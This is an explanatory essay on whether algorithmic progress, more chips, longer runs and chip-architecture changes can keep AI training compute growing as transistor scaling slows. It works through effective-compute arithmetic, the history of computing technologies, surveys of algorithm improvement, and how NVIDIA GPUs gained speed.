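# Can Better Algorithms and Architectures Replace Slowing Gains in AI Chips?

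## The argument, its terms and its arithmetic

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010, mostly because developers train their systems with far more computation and have found methods that get more out of each calculation. Part of the extra computation came from faster chips. Chip makers gained much of that speed by shrinking transistors, the electrical switches on a chip, but transistors cannot shrink forever. Some AI forecasters argue that AI will keep improving even if chips stop getting faster, because developers can buy more chips, run them for longer and write better software.

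Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) made a version of this argument for computing in general. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, they argued that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller and that the most promising gains now lie in software, algorithms and hardware design. This leaves open how large the gains will be. The claim that progress will continue is much weaker than the claim that it will continue at the same rate, as the arithmetic below shows.

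### Chips, training and algorithms

A chip is a piece of silicon with up to billions of transistors that do arithmetic. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images and do thousands of simple calculations at once. Compute per chip is the number of arithmetic operations one processor can do per second in a stated number format. The number format is how the chip stores a number, mainly how many bits it uses. A chip typically does more 8-bit than 32-bit operations per second, so a comparison that switches from 32-bit to 8-bit mixes a gain in speed with a loss of precision.

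Current AI models are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. After training, the computer uses the model to answer questions with the parameters fixed, which is called inference. The argument about chips is mainly about training. Hernandez and Brown (2020) studied training in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* because they cared more about which systems developers can produce than about what those systems cost to run, and the same reason applies here.

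Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives a figure of around 700,000 operations for the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, and an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

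An algorithm is a set of instructions for carrying out a sequence of operations. In AI, the term covers the rule for adjusting a model's parameters, the balance between network size and the amount of training data, and the design of the network. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute.

Engineers use the word "architecture" for two different things. Chip architecture is the design of a processor: its arithmetic units, instructions, number formats and memory. Model architecture is the design of a neural network, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time, or the transformer, which can relate all the words of a passage to each other at once. A better model architecture counts as algorithmic progress. A better chip architecture makes the chip faster, so it can't count as a replacement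 for faster chips. It can replace gains in process technology, the manufacturing method that sets how small and efficient transistors are. Compute per chip may therefore keep growing even if transistors have stopped shrinking.

### Effective compute as a product

How much computation does a training run use? Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, a magazine article on hardware and AI, gives the answer as a multiplication: training time, times the number of processors, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice. With one more term for the quality of the methods, the multiplication becomes

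effective compute = compute per chip × number of chips × running time × share of peak speed achieved × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so developers achieve 30 to 75 per cent of peak speed at best, according to Asterisk. At 40 per cent, the run comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer's methods are three times as efficient as an older reference method, the effective compute is about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what the older method would have needed to produce an equally good model.

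The hardware terms are bookkeeping. Multiply them and the result is training compute, by definition. Algorithmic efficiency has no such meter, and researchers have to infer it from results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, treat one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result on a benchmark, a standard test, with half the compute. The usual name for this ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe for it:

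1. Train a model with compute C under the old method, as efficiently as that method allows, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C under the new method and measure its performance, which should be higher.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues devised this measure for techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it works for training methods as well. They also warn against reading too much into a single figure, because the ratio depends on the model family and the test. A model that has learned to use a calculator may show a large gain in arithmetic and little elsewhere, whereas five times the training compute tends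 to help with tasks of all kinds.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods used. Hernandez and Brown explained the idea by asking how much more compute than in 2012 it would take to match the systems of 2018 using 2012 methods, scaled up with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no cleverer techniques. They estimated 7.5 million times as much, by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, and they were right to, because the 25-fold gain came from one image recognition task, while the largest runs of 2018 were for other tasks, such as playing Go.

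The product does not include money, but money limits how many chips a developer can buy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) divides the path from spending to performance into two steps. Price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations can produce. Price-performance does not always rise with compute per chip. If a chip is twice as fast at twice the price, a developer on a fixed budget gets no more compute, but if it is no faster and half the price, the same developer can buy twice as many. A stall in compute per chip therefore limits developers most when chip prices also stop falling.

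### What happens when one factor stops growing

When a quantity is the product of several parts, its yearly growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and each part's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by that sum. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method on the historical record of training compute.

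The figures in the following table are illustrative. They are round numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per chip | 1.4× | 0.336 | 15% |
| Number of chips | 1.8× | 0.588 | 27% |
| Running time | 1.2× | 0.182 | 8% |
| Share of peak speed | 1.0× | 0 | 0% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.0× | 1.099 | 50% |
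| Effective compute | 9.1× | 2.205 | 100% |

At a growth rate of 9.1-fold a year, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months. (The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.) If compute per chip stopped growing, its yearly growth factor would fall from 1.4 to 1. Effective compute would then grow about 6.5-fold a year and double about every 4.5 months.

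Over five years, the faster path multiplies effective compute by about 61,000 and the slower path by about 11,000, a gap of more than five to one. But the slower path reaches 61,000 only about eleven months later. Forecasters can almost ignore that delay if they want to know whether AI systems will be much better in five years, but not if they want to know in which year a system will pass some threshold.

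To close the gap, some other factor must grow faster than before. If algorithms alone make up the loss, they must improve 4.2-fold a year instead of threefold, since 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. Algorithmic efficiency would then have to double every 5.8 months instead of every 7.6. If the number of chips makes up the loss, it must grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold, and if chip prices stay constant, spending on chips must grow at the same rate. If running time also stops growing, algorithms must improve about fivefold a year. If growth in compute per chip slows to 1.2-fold a year rather than stopping, algorithms must improve 3.5-fold a year.

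The faster the other factors grow, the smaller the share of total growth lost when compute per chip stalls. Training compute grows about threefold a year in the table, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the measured growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes threefold a year as the current trend in algorithmic progress.

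### Five premises and two conclusions

The argument rests on five premises:

1. AI progress follows effective compute, which is a product of several factors.
2. Gains in compute per chip will slow.
3. The other factors have room left to grow.
4. The other factors can grow without faster chips.
5. The other factors will speed up by enough to make up the loss.

The weak conclusion, that progress continues at some rate, follows from premises 1, 3 and 4. The strong conclusion, that progress continues at the same rate, needs premise 5 as well. Premise 2 gives the reason for the argument, since without a slowdown there is nothing to replace. The speed at which algorithms already improve does not establish the strong conclusion, because the 9.1 in the table already includes their threefold yearly gain, so that gain cannot also replace the missing 1.4.

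Careful statements of the argument have often stopped at the weak conclusion. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* expects substantial gains from software, algorithms and hardware design, but calls them "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns. In 2023 Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall that he expected a different factor, growth in spending, to stall. Developers would keep raising their spending until more compute no longer paid for itself. Training compute would then grow more slowly, because only the falling price of computation would still push it up.

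Each premise could turn out to be false, and different evidence would count against each.

The claim that progress follows a product of factors is safe for the hardware terms. It would fail if models with equal effective compute differed greatly in ability, or if gains in one factor shrank when another changed. Some evidence already shows that gains do not always multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements in training methods, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains from a list of inventions can therefore overstate the algorithmic term. This is less of a problem for the product itself, because a researcher can still measure the combined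 gain and use that. The lack of a term for data is a bigger weakness. Henshall counts data as a separate input from compute and algorithms, and if developers ran short of useful text, extra compute would improve models less than the formula implies.

Compute per chip would keep growing at its old rate after process technology stalled if new chip architectures provided enough extra speed. Progress would then continue without better algorithms having to make up for a hardware slowdown. A test for such a slowdown has to hold the number format constant.

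Some factors have much more room to grow than others. The share of peak speed cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a developer who achieves 40 per cent can gain at most a one-time factor of 2.5. Running time is also limited, since Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. Algorithms have no known ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the remaining gain in training efficiency at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, with a range from nine to fifteen, but this is a guess about a distant limit and is little help in predicting the next five years. A factor saturates when it approaches its limit and its growth rate falls towards zero. Premise 3 would be false if the factors that now account for most of the growth were all close to saturation. If only one saturated, total growth would slow but not stop.

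Even a factor with plenty of room to grow might depend on faster chips. Asterisk notes that adding chips to a training run lowers the share of peak speed they reach, because more time goes into sending data between them. Doubling the number of chips may therefore add less than doubling their speed. Algorithmic progress could also depend on hardware. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past gain they could account for to scale-dependent improvements, which are changes in method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as more compute is used. They conclude that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Premise 4 would be false if algorithmic gains stopped whenever compute per chip stopped growing. A milder dependence would only weaken it, because more chips and longer runs would still raise training compute about 2.2-fold a year, based on the figures in the table.

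Premise 5 requires algorithms to improve faster once chips stop improving. That might happen if developers moved money and talent from hardware to research, or if AI systems took over part of the research. A steady record of algorithmic progress, however fast, does not show that either will happen. To support the premise, the rate of algorithmic improvement would have to rise after chips stopped getting faster, from threefold to 4.2-fold a year in the table's terms. If the rate stayed at threefold and no other factor sped up, the strong conclusion would be false, but the weak one would still stand.

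## Whether new technologies take over as old ones run out

Engineers built calculating machines with several other technologies before transistors, and those also reached their limits. Kurzweil (2005) uses this history to make the boldest version of the argument about chips. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that a new computing technology has taken over each time an old one reached its limits, so the overall trend continued. If he is right, a forecaster can expect something to replace shrinking transistors without knowing what it will be. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* argues more modestly that programmers and chip designers can still achieve particular gains, and doesn't promise a steady trend.

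### A chain of S-curves

An S-curve is a graph of a technology's performance over time. Early versions improve slowly, because engineers are still learning how to build them. Performance then rises quickly, and levels off as the technology nears its limits.

Kurzweil counts five technologies in the history of computing. Electromechanical machines tabulated the 1890 United States census. Relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, followed around 1940. Vacuum tubes replaced them within a few years, and single transistors replaced the tubes from the late 1950s. Integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon, took over in the 1960s and are still in use.

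Moore's law describes only the last of these. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one S-curve in a longer chain, so he thinks computing would keep growing after it ends. He proposed three-dimensional molecular computing, probably with carbon nanotubes, as the sixth technology.

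He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and success brings in more money and talent, so technology improves exponentially and the doubling time gets shorter. Over the twentieth century, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money could buy rose by roughly fourteen orders of magnitude, doubling every two years or slightly longer on average. No single technology accounts for all of that growth.

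### What a steady trend requires

A chain of S-curves does not automatically add up to a steady exponential. Suppose the trend doubles every T years, and a technology improves performance G-fold between the day it takes over and the day it reaches its limit. The time until the trend needs a successor is

interval = T × log₂ G

With a doubling time of two years and a 100-fold gain, the interval is 2 × 6.64, or 13.3 years. A successor must therefore be ready about every 13 years. The interval changes with the size of the gain:

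| Gain from one technology | Years until the trend needs a successor |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.6 |
| 100-fold | 13.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 39.9 |

The trend stays steady only if each gain is proportional to the wait for the next technology. Nothing about S-curves guarantees this. If every successor in the 100-fold case came five years late, the average doubling time would rise from 2 years to about 2.75. After fifty years, performance would have grown about 290,000-fold instead of 34 million-fold. Someone looking back would still see new technologies replacing old ones and exponential growth on average, but a forecast based on the old rate would be too high by a factor of more than 100.

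The successor also has to catch up before it can take over. If it starts at a tenth of the old technology's final performance and doubles every two years, it needs 6.6 years to match it. Engineers would therefore have to start work on it well before the old technology stalled. The successor would also have to improve 1,000-fold in total to add 100-fold to the trend.

The technologies actually led for very different lengths of time. Relays led for only a few years, while integrated circuits have now lasted about as long as the four earlier technologies combined, counting from 1900. Integrated circuits also changed a great deal in that time, so a believer in the pattern can call each large change in chip design a new technology or count them all as the fifth. Almost any history could be made to fit this way, which makes the theory hard to test and less useful for predicting dates.

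The economist Arnold Kling made a related objection to Kurzweil's forecast, which depends on the cost of computing continuing to halve at the old rate after chip makers can no longer shrink transistors. Kurzweil listed several technologies that might follow, but Kling said Kurzweil gave no reason why they should improve at the same speed. Kling compared this to the familiar mistake in economics of extending a past trend through a period when the underlying structure changes.

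Kurzweil answered the more general objection that exponential trends do not last forever. He wrote that progress in individual technologies does level off, but that the physical limits of computation are so distant that they hardly matter for now. His argument helps show whether more progress is possible, but forecasters can't use it to predict whether the next technology will arrive in 13 years or in 40.

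### Problems with the historical record

Even the growth rate of the fifth technology is open to dispute. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi reviewed the evidence and found that people had stretched the law far beyond Moore's original claim, which was about the number of components that made a chip cheapest to manufacture. Others applied the law to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. According to Kling's summary of Tuomi's findings, the popular versions put the doubling time at 18 months, but the data suggest it is closer to three years.

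Doubling time matters a lot over long periods. In thirty years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about a million-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows about a thousand-fold.

Kurzweil replied that the number of transistors is only one factor in performance. He preferred to measure computing speed per unit of cost, which also captures faster clocks and better designs. That is a reasonable choice, and Tuomi's longer doubling time would still be exponential growth. But Kurzweil's reply leaves the rate of growth in doubt. Computing also has many measures of progress, such as transistor counts, clock speed, the speed of a single processor core, calculations per dollar and calculations per unit of energy, so anyone who chooses among them after the fact can pick one that kept growing.

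Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, shows how much the choice matters. The processor in IBM's first personal computer ran at about 5 megahertz in 1981. By 2000 the fastest desktop chips ran at about 2 gigahertz, a 400-fold gain in 19 years, or a doubling every 2.2 years. A forecaster in 2000 had as good a reason to extend this trend as any other in computing. Then heat became a problem because smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power (the end of Dennard scaling), and clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. They have less than doubled since 2002, while the old trend would have raised them nearly 2,000-fold.

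Chip makers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip. Total speed kept rising for work that programmers could divide among the cores. But no new technology returned clock speed to its old trend, and tasks that had to run one step after another lost most of their yearly speed gains. The National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications* reports that single-core performance doubled about every two years for several decades up to the early 2000s, and warns that users can no longer depend on such gains.

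A successor technology arrived for calculations per dollar but not for clock speed. This happened to suit AI training, which consists largely of calculations that many cores can do at the same time. A forecaster could not have learned from the shape of the earlier curves that the work could be divided this way.

The history of airliners shows that a new technology can work and still be too expensive to replace the one before it. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour. Jet engines then replaced propellers on long routes, much as the S-curve theory would predict, and by the late 1950s the Boeing 707 cruised at roughly 900. Most airliners still fly at about that speed. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew at about twice the speed of sound, but it used too much fuel and was too noisy to replace ordinary jets, and airlines retired it in 2003. Computing faces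 a similar problem, because the cost of a new chip factory has tended to double about every four years, and chip makers can only afford one if their market keeps growing.

Two marketing researchers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, tested the S-curve theory more systematically in 2005. They traced 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. The theory predicts that a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, improves along a smooth S-curve, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Most of the technologies didn't follow this pattern. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and the curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed. Fourteen is a small sample, but the result suggests that it is hard to predict from a graph when a new technology will overtake an old one, because a flat stretch might be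 the end of a technology's progress or a pause before its next jump.

### Speed that programmers left unused

The modest version of the argument does not depend on a new technology arriving on time. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes three kinds of opportunity to improve computing performance. Programmers can remove wasteful code and fit their programs to the hardware. Researchers can find new algorithms, especially for new kinds of problem and machine. Chip designers can simplify processors and specialise them for particular tasks.

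The main example under the first heading is multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. To find one entry of the result, a computer multiplies each number in a row of the first table by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the products. It does this for almost 17 million entries, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations.

The whole program takes only a few lines in the programming language Python, but it runs very slowly. FastCode, which publishes teaching material on fast programming, timed one version at 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours. The computer was doing about 6.5 million useful operations a second, although a modern processor can do billions.

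Leiserson and his co-authors then improved the program one step at a time on an 18-core Intel processor. Intel (2020) reproduced their cumulative speed-ups in a conference talk. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the gain from that step.

| Version | What changed | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Starting point | – | 1 |
| Java | A language that runs with less overhead | 11 | 11 |
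| C | Direct translation into machine instructions | 4.3 | 47 |
| Parallel loops | Work spread over the processor's cores | 7.8 | 366 |
| Parallel divide and conquer | Tables split into blocks that fit in fast memory | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| Vectorization | One instruction applied to several numbers at once | 3.5 | 23,224 |
| AVX intrinsics | Special Intel instructions chosen by hand | 2.7 | 62,806 |

Python is slow because it works out what each line means every time the line runs. Java and C avoid most of that work. The next step divides the loops among 18 cores, but the program becomes only 7.8 times as fast, since the cores spend much of their time waiting for data. Splitting the tables into smaller blocks fixes this, because each block stays in the small, fast memory next to a core while the core uses it many times. This step brings the largest gain. The last two steps use circuits that can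 multiply several pairs of numbers at once.

A gain of 62,806-fold equals almost 16 doublings, or about 32 years of progress at one doubling every two years. That does not by itself show that software could replace a generation of better chips.

The first 47-fold speedup comes from removing Python's overhead. The remaining speedup, about 1,300-fold, comes from using cores, fast memory and special circuits that chip makers had already built. As Intel's presentation put it, "we haven't fully exploited what was given to us by Moore!" Much of the software gain therefore came from hardware improvements that programmers had not yet used, and they can make that gain only once. After that, the program runs so close to the processor's peak speed that little further speedup is possible.

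AI developers already have most of the 60,000-fold speedup. Matrix multiplication, the calculation in the example, makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and specialists have spent years tuning it. Researchers write their training programs in Python, but the heavy arithmetic runs in faster code underneath. Developers can still close the gap to the chip's peak speed, but that would make the code a few times faster at most.

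The example is a better guide to ordinary software, where much waste remains. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Leiserson explained why. Until about 2004, chips improved so quickly that programmers had little reason to work hard on making programs faster, and fast code is often difficult to read. As chip gains slow, more of this work becomes worth doing, though someone still has to do it separately for each program. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* says the best prospects are in large system components, where a single improvement can be worth the effort.

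### How fast algorithms improve outside AI

Leiserson and his co-authors warned that such gains would be uneven, and a broad survey of algorithms supports this. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

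Earlier claims rested on much less evidence. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the American president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson point out that the council's evidence came from one kind of problem, solving systems of linear equations.

Their measure is the number of steps an algorithm needs as the size of the problem, n, grows. A simple method for putting file names in alphabetical order might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, which is 500,500 for a list of 1,000. When n is large, the squared term matters most, so computer scientists say that the method takes on the order of n² steps. A better sorting method takes on the order of n log n, or roughly 10,000 steps for the same list. To get a yearly rate, Sherry and Thompson divide the old number of steps by the new one and spread the gain over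 the years it took:

yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/years) − 1

For hardware, they used results from 1978 to 2017 on the SPECInt benchmark, a standard test of processor speed. The doubling times in the table follow from their median rates.

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Doubling time | Families that beat hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 11.9 years | 18% |
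| 1 million | 15% | 5.0 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

Rates of improvement vary widely around the median. Just under half of the families hardly improved, even on large problems. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because someone found a way to avoid checking an exponentially growing number of possibilities. In such cases a better algorithm can solve problems that no realistic amount of hardware could have handled with the old one. Forecasters can therefore say very little about how fast a problem's algorithms will improve if they know only that it is a computing problem.

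The gains also come in jumps, and a family had on average only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had brought this down to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes on the order of n. For a list of a million numbers, these improvements cut the number of steps about a trillion-fold. No further progress by this measure is possible, because any method has to read every number at least once.

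A better algorithm often helps more on larger problems. Finding the nearest point to a given point in a set of n points once took on the order of n steps, and better methods cut this to log n. The gain is about 15-fold with 100 points and almost 4 million-fold with 100 million. For the median family of algorithms, gains overtake those from hardware only when n reaches about a trillion. If computers stopped getting more powerful and problems stopped growing, part of this benefit would stop growing too.

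Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have mattered especially in machine learning, because its data sets are so large. Their survey does not measure this directly, so progress in AI algorithms needs its own measurements. They counted only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and the methods used to train neural networks offer no such guarantee. They also left out methods that save memory or spread the same work over more processors, both of which matter a great deal in AI.

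Theoretical gains can also fail to carry over to real computers. The fastest known methods for multiplying very large matrices, which descend from the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, have so much overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody uses them. They reconstructed the full number of steps for 65 per cent of their algorithm families and found that this problem was rare. But the exception matters for AI, because AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices. More broadly, Mytton questioned in *Paper notes* how many published algorithms ever reach the programs that most people write.

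The survey shows no sign that algorithms improved faster when progress in processors slowed, so it offers no precedent for expecting them to fill the gap left by hardware. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families known at the time, and in later decades the rate fell. Some algorithms had already reached their mathematical optimum, and the easier discoveries may have run out. Researchers may also have moved to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out, so the fall does not prove that work on algorithms as a whole slowed down.

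Hardware and algorithms might slow down together. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a blog post, suggests that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but need better computers to try them out. If so, algorithms that run one step at a time should have improved more slowly once single-core speeds stalled, while parallel algorithms should have kept improving at the same rate. The idea is plausible, but it is not tested by this survey, which does not count parallel versions of algorithms as improvements.

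### How far the pattern can be trusted

The history gives fair support for expecting computing to keep improving in some way, but little reason to expect the old rate to continue. Calculations per dollar kept growing through four changes of technology, and ordinary software still contains a lot of waste. However, those changes came at irregular intervals, some measures stalled for good, and the gains from algorithms varied so much between problems that an average is almost useless for predicting the gain on any one problem.

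Four handovers are also a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how likely another is. If something has happened on all n occasions so far, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) under the rule. After four successes, that is 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and the chance of two more in a row is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because Kurzweil chose his measure after seeing which one had kept growing. They are also only the chances that a successor arrives at some point, not that it arrives within 13 years or improves as fast as the technology before it.

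Past successors existed as working devices well before they took over, so looking for the next one is a better test than counting earlier ones. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, about a decade before transistor computers became common, and engineers built the first integrated circuits in 1958, several years before computers relied on them. Kurzweil named carbon nanotubes as the successor to silicon in 2005, but in 2026 developers still train AI models on silicon chips, and no rival technology is close to replacing them. For the next several years, any growth in compute per chip will probably have to come from better use of silicon.

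## How chips kept getting faster as transistor gains slowed

Chip designers have had to make better use of silicon since the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors stopped bringing much higher clock speeds. AI chips have still sped up almost as quickly as desktop processors did in the late 1990s. Most of the gain came from changes in chip architecture and number format, and designers can make several of those changes only once.

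### Why smaller transistors once gave free speed

Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip, not how fast they run. The gains in speed came from Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. They calculated how a transistor's power use changes when engineers shrink it and lower its voltage together.

A chip uses much of its power to switch transistors on and off. For a whole circuit, this power is roughly

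power = α × C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, or the electric charge the circuit stores per volt. V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed, and α is the fraction of the circuit that switches in each cycle. The voltage is squared, so lowering it saves a lot of power.

If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.41 times smaller, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.41 times as fast. The table shows the new values as multiples of the old ones.

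| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

If the voltage falls too, the chip can do 2.8 times as many operations per second without getting hotter. With a new generation every two years, speed would double every 16 months, and existing programs would run faster with no extra work from programmers.

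But engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt cut from the voltage at which it switches on. By the mid-2000s, engineers had cut supply voltages from 5 volts to about 1, and leakage had become a serious drain on power. Voltages have fallen only slightly since then.

At a fixed voltage, the same shrink doubles the heat from each square millimetre. To stay within the old power limit, engineers would have to cut the clock speed to 0.71 of its former value, so twice as many transistors would do only 1.4 times the work. In this simple model, the time needed to double the work rises from 16 months to four years. Moore's law could continue after Dennard scaling ended, but designers had to get more arithmetic from each unit of energy.

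### From several cores to matrix units

Matrix multiplication suited the new conditions well because a computer can work out each entry of the result without waiting for the others, as in the earlier example with two tables of 4,096 rows and columns.

Designers began by putting several cores on a chip. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of clock speed. Doubling the speed of one core can therefore take eight times the power, while adding a second core at the original speed only doubles it. The cores can then split a matrix multiplication, each calculating some of the rows.

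GPUs went much further, with thousands of simple cores. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern design to 2006. That year NVIDIA, which now sells most datacentre GPUs, replaced several kinds of specialised graphics circuit with uniform cores that could do general arithmetic. Groups of these cores carry out the same instruction on different numbers, so a GPU can process thousands of matrix entries at once.

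Simple cores also waste less energy. In an example from *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), an ordinary processor core uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on one instruction, but adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes only 0.032 picojoules. Almost all the rest goes on fetching and decoding the instruction and organising the work.

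GPUs have this overhead too, though less of it, and NVIDIA reduced its effect by making each instruction do more arithmetic. The table's energy figures and the 30 picojoules of overhead per instruction come from Dally. The last column is total energy divided by the number of operations.

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
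| Four multiplications and four additions | 8 | 6 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices, added to a third | 128 | 110 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

NVIDIA's V100 chip introduced the matrix instruction in 2017, using circuits NVIDIA calls tensor cores. They multiply small blocks of the two tables and add up the results, so the example takes about 1.1 billion block operations instead of 69 billion separate multiply-and-add steps. Energy per operation falls about 14-fold. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11 per cent.

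### Shorter numbers, skipped zeros and double chips

A chip multiplies numbers much as a person does long multiplication, by combining every digit of one with every digit of the other. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers involves 1,024 pairs of bits, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers involves 256, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally puts the energy used by a 32-bit whole-number multiplication at 3.1 picojoules and by an 8-bit one at 0.2. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and take less time to move.

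Neural networks can use numbers with fewer bits because small rounding errors usually do little harm to their predictions. NVIDIA added 16-bit arithmetic to its datacentre chips in 2016 and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, in practice, halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed instead of quadrupling it. One likely reason is that halving the bits only halves the work of moving numbers around the chip.

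Since 2020, NVIDIA's chips have also been able to skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the tensor cores skip those two and work up to twice as fast. This helps only if developers can first set half the parameters to zero in the right pattern without spoiling the model. Sparsity is easier to use in inference than in training, where the parameters keep changing.

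The latest way to make chips faster is to use more silicon in each one. A chip maker can print a single piece of silicon, or die, only up to a certain size. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips of 2024 join two dies of the largest possible size with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second. Programs treat the pair as one GPU, and each die can calculate half of a matrix. This doubles the compute per chip by doubling the silicon, and Dally admitted in his Singapore lecture that with this step "we kind of cheated a little bit".

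### Where Dally's 1,000-fold gain came from

In 2023 Dally said that NVIDIA had made single-chip inference 1,000 times as fast in ten years. Merritt, in the NVIDIA blog article *Heeding Huang's Law*, credits the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with first naming this trend after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Dally (2024) extended the comparison to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, his slides for a National Academies workshop.

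| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Main basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | 32-bit |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 32-bit |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16-bit |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit, tensor cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 8-bit, tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 8-bit, with sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit, with sparsity |
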